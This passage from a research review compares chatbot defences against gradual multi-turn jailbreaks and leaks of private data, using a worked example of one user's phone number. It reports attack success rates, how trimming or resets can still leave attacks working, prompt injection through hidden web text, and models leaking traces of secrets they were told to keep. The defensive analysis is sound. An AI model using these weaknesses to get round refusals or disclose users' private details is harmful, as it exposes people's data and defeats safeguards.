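Many automated attacks use a separate judge model to score each reply, then revise the next message to raise the score. D-Judge misleads these attacks by rewriting every reply so that it keeps its meaning but looks more harmful to a judge. The scores then falsely indicate that the attack is making progress. A separate check compares the two versions and rejects the rewrite if either contains a claim that the other does not support.

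Across the five attacks on GPT-4o, D-Judge cut the average success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%, a far larger reduction than any of the detectors achieved. Part of the effect comes from attacks that stop early because the attacker's judge wrongly rates them as successful. When Gong and colleagues let X-Teaming continue after it received the highest score, it succeeded in 30.8% of cases, compared with 17.0% when it stopped and 73.0% without the defence. The effect also depended on which judge the attacker used. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, D-Judge lowered X-Teaming's success rate only from 65.2% to 34.8%.

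D-Judge needs no alarm, so it avoids the base-rate problem, but its drawbacks affect every user. The rewriting model takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in an ordinary conversation, which adds about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply. Scores on a general conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, although the altered wording may have influenced the judge used in that test. Performance barely changed on a test of following exact instructions, which doesn't rely on such a judge.

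D-Judge makes harmful content harder for an automated attacker to obtain, but it does not remove that content from a reply, because its rewriting preserves meaning. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to stop someone who prepared the messages on another model and doesn't need feedback from this one. It also may not mislead a person who reads the replies and decides what to ask next.

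## What do session resets, trimming and masking achieve?

Resets and masking can keep a phone number out of the text that the model receives. An instruction to keep the number secret leaves it in that text, and detectors assess the conversation without changing it. A reset can also remove earlier turns that have weakened a refusal, which masking cannot do. Researchers have measured masking on single messages in some detail. Most of the other defences are common engineering practice or proposals, and few published studies test them against re-disclosure or gradual attacks.

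### One phone number over eleven turns

Suppose Marta gives her phone number at turn 1 for the message to her landlord and discusses the boiler until turn 4. She changes the subject to Lisbon at turn 5 and mentions the lump at turn 9. At turn 11 someone asks the chatbot for the number, perhaps Marta, who wants it in a second message to the landlord, or her son, who has picked up the family tablet. Without any defence, the number is still in the active context. The models that Maldonado Romero tested revealed phone numbers in 46% to 71% of their replies.

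The example for the other failure is a different user who spends ten turns leading up to a request that the model should refuse, and makes it at turn 11. In the table, which covers both cases, the application resets, trims or summarises the conversation when the subject changes at turn 5, and masking starts at turn 1.

| Defence | Can the number leak at turn 11? | Can earlier turns still weaken a refusal? | What the user loses |
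|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | No, unless another copy comes back | Turns 1 to 4 cannot, but turns 5 to 10 can | Everything from the first four turns |
| Passing on only relevant turns | Yes, because the request makes turn 1 relevant | Yes, if the selection keeps the turns that matter | Details that the selection wrongly drops |
| Summary of old turns | Yes, if the summary includes it | Possibly | Exact wording and small details |
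| Placeholder | Only if software fills it in for the wrong person | Yes | Help that depends on the actual digits |
| Separate session for each user | Not to someone who signs in separately | Yes, within one user's session | Shared conversations |
| Record kept on the server | Yes | Yes, if the turns are genuine | Some freedom to edit the record |

### Instructions to keep a secret

An application could keep the full conversation and tell the model never to repeat the number. That may lower the risk, but one kind of disguised request got past every such instruction that Chu and colleagues tested on older models. In Holtzman and West's story-writing experiment, telling models not to reveal the secret word made it harder to identify from most models' stories. For three of the five main models, a reader's accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 78% with or without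 the instruction.

A number that a model has been told to keep secret can also affect its other replies. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that eight models refused every direct request for such a number, but several still left statistical traces of it in their answers to ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6 left stronger traces when the secrecy instructions were more emphatic.

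This effect poses little danger to Marta's number. Multi-turn prompts produced almost no traces, and the best attempt at an eight-digit number got only 41% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. But if the model had never received the number, it could not have left any traces of it.

### Clearing or trimming the history

In a full reset at turn 5, the application stops sending the old transcript and starts a new one with only the system instructions and Marta's question about Lisbon. At turn 11, the model no longer has the number to give her son, so Marta has to type it again. She also has to explain the boiler again if she wants a second message about it. If she had mentioned suicidal thoughts in the early turns, the reset would have removed that warning too.

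Marta can reset the session herself by opening a new chat. An automatic reset depends on detecting a change of subject, and several models in the Netflix tests detected changes that had not happened. An application that relied on these models might clear the conversation while she was still writing to her landlord.

A reset at turn 5 does little to stop the gradual attack. Turns 5 to 10 are still in the active context at turn 11, and the automated attacks that Wei and colleagues shortened originally had at most five turns. An attacker who stays on one subject may never trigger the reset.

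Resetting just before the final request would help more. Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a version of this called *pretext stripping*, in which the safety system judges the last request without the preceding conversation. They have not tested it as a defence, but their results for requests sent alone indicate what it might achieve. If the system refuses whenever the model would refuse the request either alone or with its history, a request must succeed in both settings, so the combined success rate can't exceed the lower of the two. For requests about illegal activity, that limit is 0.7% for GPT-4o mini, down from 33.5%, but 28.9% for GPT-5, down from 43.9%.

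The isolated check should supplement the ordinary one, because GPT-4o complied with more of the offensive requests when they arrived alone than when they followed a conversation. The limits also apply only to requests that make sense by themselves, which excludes a request for "the next step".

An application can try to keep what the user needs by passing on only the earlier turns that are relevant to the new message. A model or a separate program selects them. At turn 5 it should select none. The number is then absent while Marta plans her trip, so the model can't bring it up unasked. At turn 11 it should select turn 1, because the request refers to it, and the number then comes back whether Marta or her son asks for it.

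Even during the Lisbon turns, the protection depends on the model selecting the right earlier turns, and a model with a high over-carry rate would keep sending turn 1. If the model made the opposite mistake and left out an earlier turn that the user needs, Marta would not get her number at turn 11. Sinha and colleagues did not measure this mistake because it is hard to establish which turns are strictly necessary. They leave possible improvements, including a two-stage process and a gradual fading of older context, for future work.

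An application that trims the history also has to deal with the chatbot's replies, because deleting only Marta's words would leave a copy of her number in the message to the landlord. Prompt injection raises a similar problem. *CausalArmor* (2026) explains that removing the hidden instruction may not be enough, because reasoning the model has already written under its influence can trigger the unwanted action again.

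Trimming is a weak defence against gradual attacks. In tests by Wei and colleagues, about half of an attack's messages were enough on average for it to succeed, so cutting the older half may leave an attack that still works. Trimming may also help the attacker, since attacks that had failed were more likely to succeed when resumed from a shortened history than from the full one.

A summary replaces the old turns with a short account of them, usually written by a model. "The user asked for a message to her landlord about a broken boiler" is enough for most purposes and doesn't contain the number. But the model may include the number because it was part of the task. The application can tell the model to leave out contact details, but the model may not follow that instruction, so ordinary software should also search the finished summary for them. If the software removes the number, Marta has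 to type it again at turn 11.

A summary could strengthen or weaken refusals. A plain account of where the conversation has been heading might make the user's aim clearer, as stating the request directly did in the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues. But a summary could repeat a user's false explanation as fact. Researchers could compare the two effects by sending the same final request after the full history, after a summary and with no history.

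### Replacing the number with a stand-in

Masking replaces private values in a conversation and keeps the rest. Software on Marta's device finds the number in her first message, replaces it with a placeholder such as PHONE-1 and stores the pair in a private table. The model receives only the placeholder and writes a message to the landlord that ends with PHONE-1. The software then uses the table to restore the real number before Marta sees the message. At turn 11 the model still has only PHONE-1, regardless of how a request is worded.

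The model might alter a placeholder or make one up. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a design in which the software fills in a placeholder only if its identifier is in the private table and it passes further checks against the details stored there. The software leaves altered and invented placeholders as they are. This prevents it from inserting private text by mistake, although the user may have to correct a message by hand.

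*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) uses realistic fake values instead of placeholders, so the model would receive an invented phone number. The program keeps one history with the real number for Marta's screen and another with only the fake number for the model. A program that masked only the newest message would send the real number again with each later message, as part of the history.

In a test on 1,124 synthetic queries, the program found 99.1% of the phone numbers, while Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, found 61.4%. Jathanna also reports that no private value reached the model provider unaltered, which seems to conflict with the 0.9% of phone numbers that the program missed. Recognising only part of a number counts as a miss, so the program probably replaced part of each missed number, and the provider would have received some of the real digits but not the complete number.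 The program's detection rate may be somewhat too high, because Jathanna chose some of its settings using the same queries.

Queries with fake values stayed closer to the originals (94.9% similarity) than queries with Presidio's placeholders (81.6%). These scores don't measure the quality of the chatbot's answers. In another test, a language model that knew about the masking tried to recover 196 private values. It recovered none from the fake values and three from the placeholders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

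Fake values can make failures harder to notice. If the software failed to restore Marta's number, her landlord would receive a plausible one that might belong to a stranger, whereas PHONE-1 at the end of a message would be an obvious mistake. Jathanna found no such failures in the test. Neither method would work well if Marta asked how to write her number for calls from Portugal. The model can't reformat a placeholder because it contains none of the number's digits, and it may change a fake number's format so much that the software no longer recognises it.

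Masking can also start too late. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a program that blocks card and social security numbers at once but replaces other details only when their combination could identify someone. Each kind of detail has a weight $w$, and combinations raise the score. When $n$ kinds have appeared, the formula amounts to

$$\text{score} = \bigl(1 + \alpha(n-1)\bigr)\sum w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much combinations matter. A phone number has a weight of 0.75, a location 0.5 and a medical condition 0.85. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and count only these three details. Marta's score is 0.75 at turn 1 and $1.1 \times 1.25 = 1.375$ when she mentions Lisbon. When she mentions the lump, it reaches $1.2 \times 2.1 = 2.52$. Panjwani tested thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. With any of them, the program would first replace the phone number at turn 9.

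By then the provider has received the real number in eight requests. Rewriting the history protects later requests, but the number may still be in the provider's logs, and Panjwani designed the program to protect against people who can read those logs. The delay also affects phone numbers, which the models in PrivDrift often re-disclosed, whereas they rarely re-disclosed the card and social security numbers that the program blocks immediately. Panjwani tested the program on four synthetic conversations, which is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

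Neither SurrogateShield nor CAMP would stop Marta's son from getting her number. Both programs hide the user's real values from the company that runs the model, then restore them before showing the reply to whoever is using the application. If her son asked at turn 11, the model would answer with a stand-in and the software would replace it with her number. The checks in *PromptGraph* establish that a placeholder is genuine, but they don't establish whether the person asking may see the value behind it.

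To avoid disclosing the phone number again, the software would have to check who has signed in before filling it in. For an email or a booking form, it would also have to check where the number is going. Then, if text hidden on a web page caused the assistant to send PHONE-1 to a stranger, the stranger would receive only the placeholder. Combining masking with access control in this way is sensible, but the published tests of these programs don't cover it.

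### Rewriting a message before sending it

Users can also leave private details out from the start. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps them do this. A small language model on the user's own device identifies the user's goal and the sensitive details the task doesn't need, then suggests a version of the message without those details. The user can accept the suggestion, edit it or send the original.

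In one example, a single parent called Jane asks about affordable treatment for diabetes. The tool keeps the mention of diabetes and removes her name and family situation. It also removes the word "affordable", so it can remove details the user cares about.

The researchers tested three small models on 2,849 single messages from real users to chatbots. They scored privacy by how different the unnecessary details in the new version of a message were from those in the original, and usefulness by the share of necessary details that had a close enough match. On scales from 0 to 1, privacy scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 and usefulness scores from 0.51 to 0.61. The researchers also used a larger model to score 100 messages for each version of the tool. Its privacy scores were similar, but its usefulness scores were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.86. Ngong and colleagues attribute the gap to the first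 method's narrow matching of details, which can lower the score when wording changes harmlessly.

A perfect privacy score can also be misleading. The tool rewrote a request for a Valentine's Day poem to the user's wife and scored 1.0, although the new version still contained her first name. The scoring method gives 1.0 whenever the judge finds no unnecessary details in one of the two versions, so the judge may have decided that the poem needed a name. The new version left out that she was his wife and that the poem was for Valentine's Day, details that probably mattered more to the poem than her name.

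The tool might suggest that Marta ask for a message with a blank for her phone number. If she accepted, the number would never enter the conversation, so nobody could obtain it from the model at turn 11. But the tool might reasonably treat the number as necessary, since she asked for it to appear in the message. It would then stay in the history after turn 5, when it is no longer relevant to the new subject. The tests used single messages, so they don't show how the tool would handle a detail that becomes unnecessary later.

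Ngong and colleagues add that the tool is unsuitable for tasks where the text must stay intact, such as translating a legal document, and suggest using placeholders instead. The tool also does not prevent gradual attacks, because an attacker can ignore its suggestions.

### Separating users and protecting the record

Session separation gives each person their own transcript. When Marta's son signs in on the tablet, the application loads his conversations and not hers, so the model has no number to reveal. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It fails if he picks up the tablet while she is still signed in, and it doesn't protect against an instruction hidden in a document that Marta asks the assistant to read.

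The separation must also cover anything the application carries between conversations, such as the notes that caused the leaks in the MuPPET tests. Strict separation doesn't work for families and teams that want one shared conversation. Placeholders with a check on each reader would suit them better.

Separating sessions does not strengthen refusals against gradual attacks, because these usually involve one user in one session, where all of that user's earlier turns remain. Separation even helps an attacker who splits a request across sessions.

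Storing the conversation history on the provider's server protects it from changes. The user's software sends only the new message, and the provider adds it to the stored history before passing everything to the model. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure recommends this in *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*. Services that accept the history from the user's software can receive replies that the model never gave.

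He also suggests that providers that don't want to store conversations could sign them instead. The provider uses a secret key to calculate a code from the history and returns the code with each reply. When the history comes back with the next message, the provider checks it against the code, and a changed history would fail the check.

Neither method hides Marta's number, since a faithful record includes it. Both also preserve a genuine conversation that leads gradually to a forbidden request. They can also interfere with the other defences, because an application that deletes or masks an old turn changes the history. The provider would have to either offer its own way to remove text or sign the edited version. Masking from turn 1 avoids this conflict, because the record contains PHONE-1 from the beginning.

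### What survives a reset

After a full reset, the number can return through persistent memory. If the service saved it as a fact about Marta at turn 1, it may add the number to the new conversation along with the system instructions. Deleting the old chat may not delete the saved memory, so Marta would have to delete each separately.

Some services offer temporary chats, which stay out of the user's visible history. Before relying on one, Marta should check whether it uses memories from other chats, whether it can create new memories and how long the provider keeps a copy. Opening a temporary chat at turn 5 doesn't delete what the service saved from turns 1 to 4.

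Stored memories can influence replies without appearing in them. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier on Claude Opus 4.6's replies to routine tasks to tell whether a particular memory was in the model's input. It detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. The test covered 15 facts from one user profile, and the classifier did not recover the memories' contents. Still, a service that promises a fresh start should keep old memories out of the input instead of relying on the model not to mention them.

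Summaries can retain the number in the same way. An application might clear the transcript but carry its last summary into the new session, where each later summary copies the number again. Provider logs don't normally feed into the model's replies, so Marta's son won't get the number from a log through the chatbot. But an employee or intruder with access to the log could still read it.

A reset deletes the conversation, but a user carrying out a gradual attack still has the same intention, keeps any useful answers, and can go on splitting the request across sessions.

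### Which defence suits which failure

Masking from the first message is the best choice for preventing re-disclosure, provided that the software checks who is asking before it fills in the number. Separate sessions give that check a reliable basis. If Marta doesn't expect to need the number again, deleting it from the transcript and from memory is simpler, and retyping it at turn 11 takes little effort. Health worries and family troubles are harder to mask because they have no fixed format, so a user who has finished with such a subject is better off starting a new chat without carried-over memories.

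For gradual attacks, the most promising of these defences is to judge the final request both with and without its history, though this still needs to be tested directly. Keeping the conversation record on the server or signing it would rule out false earlier turns. An application can also repeat its safety instructions without deleting anything the user needs, and doing so reduced drift somewhat in other tasks. A detector still has to read the whole conversation to judge requests that make sense only in context, and a reset at the wrong moment would erase the evidence it needs.
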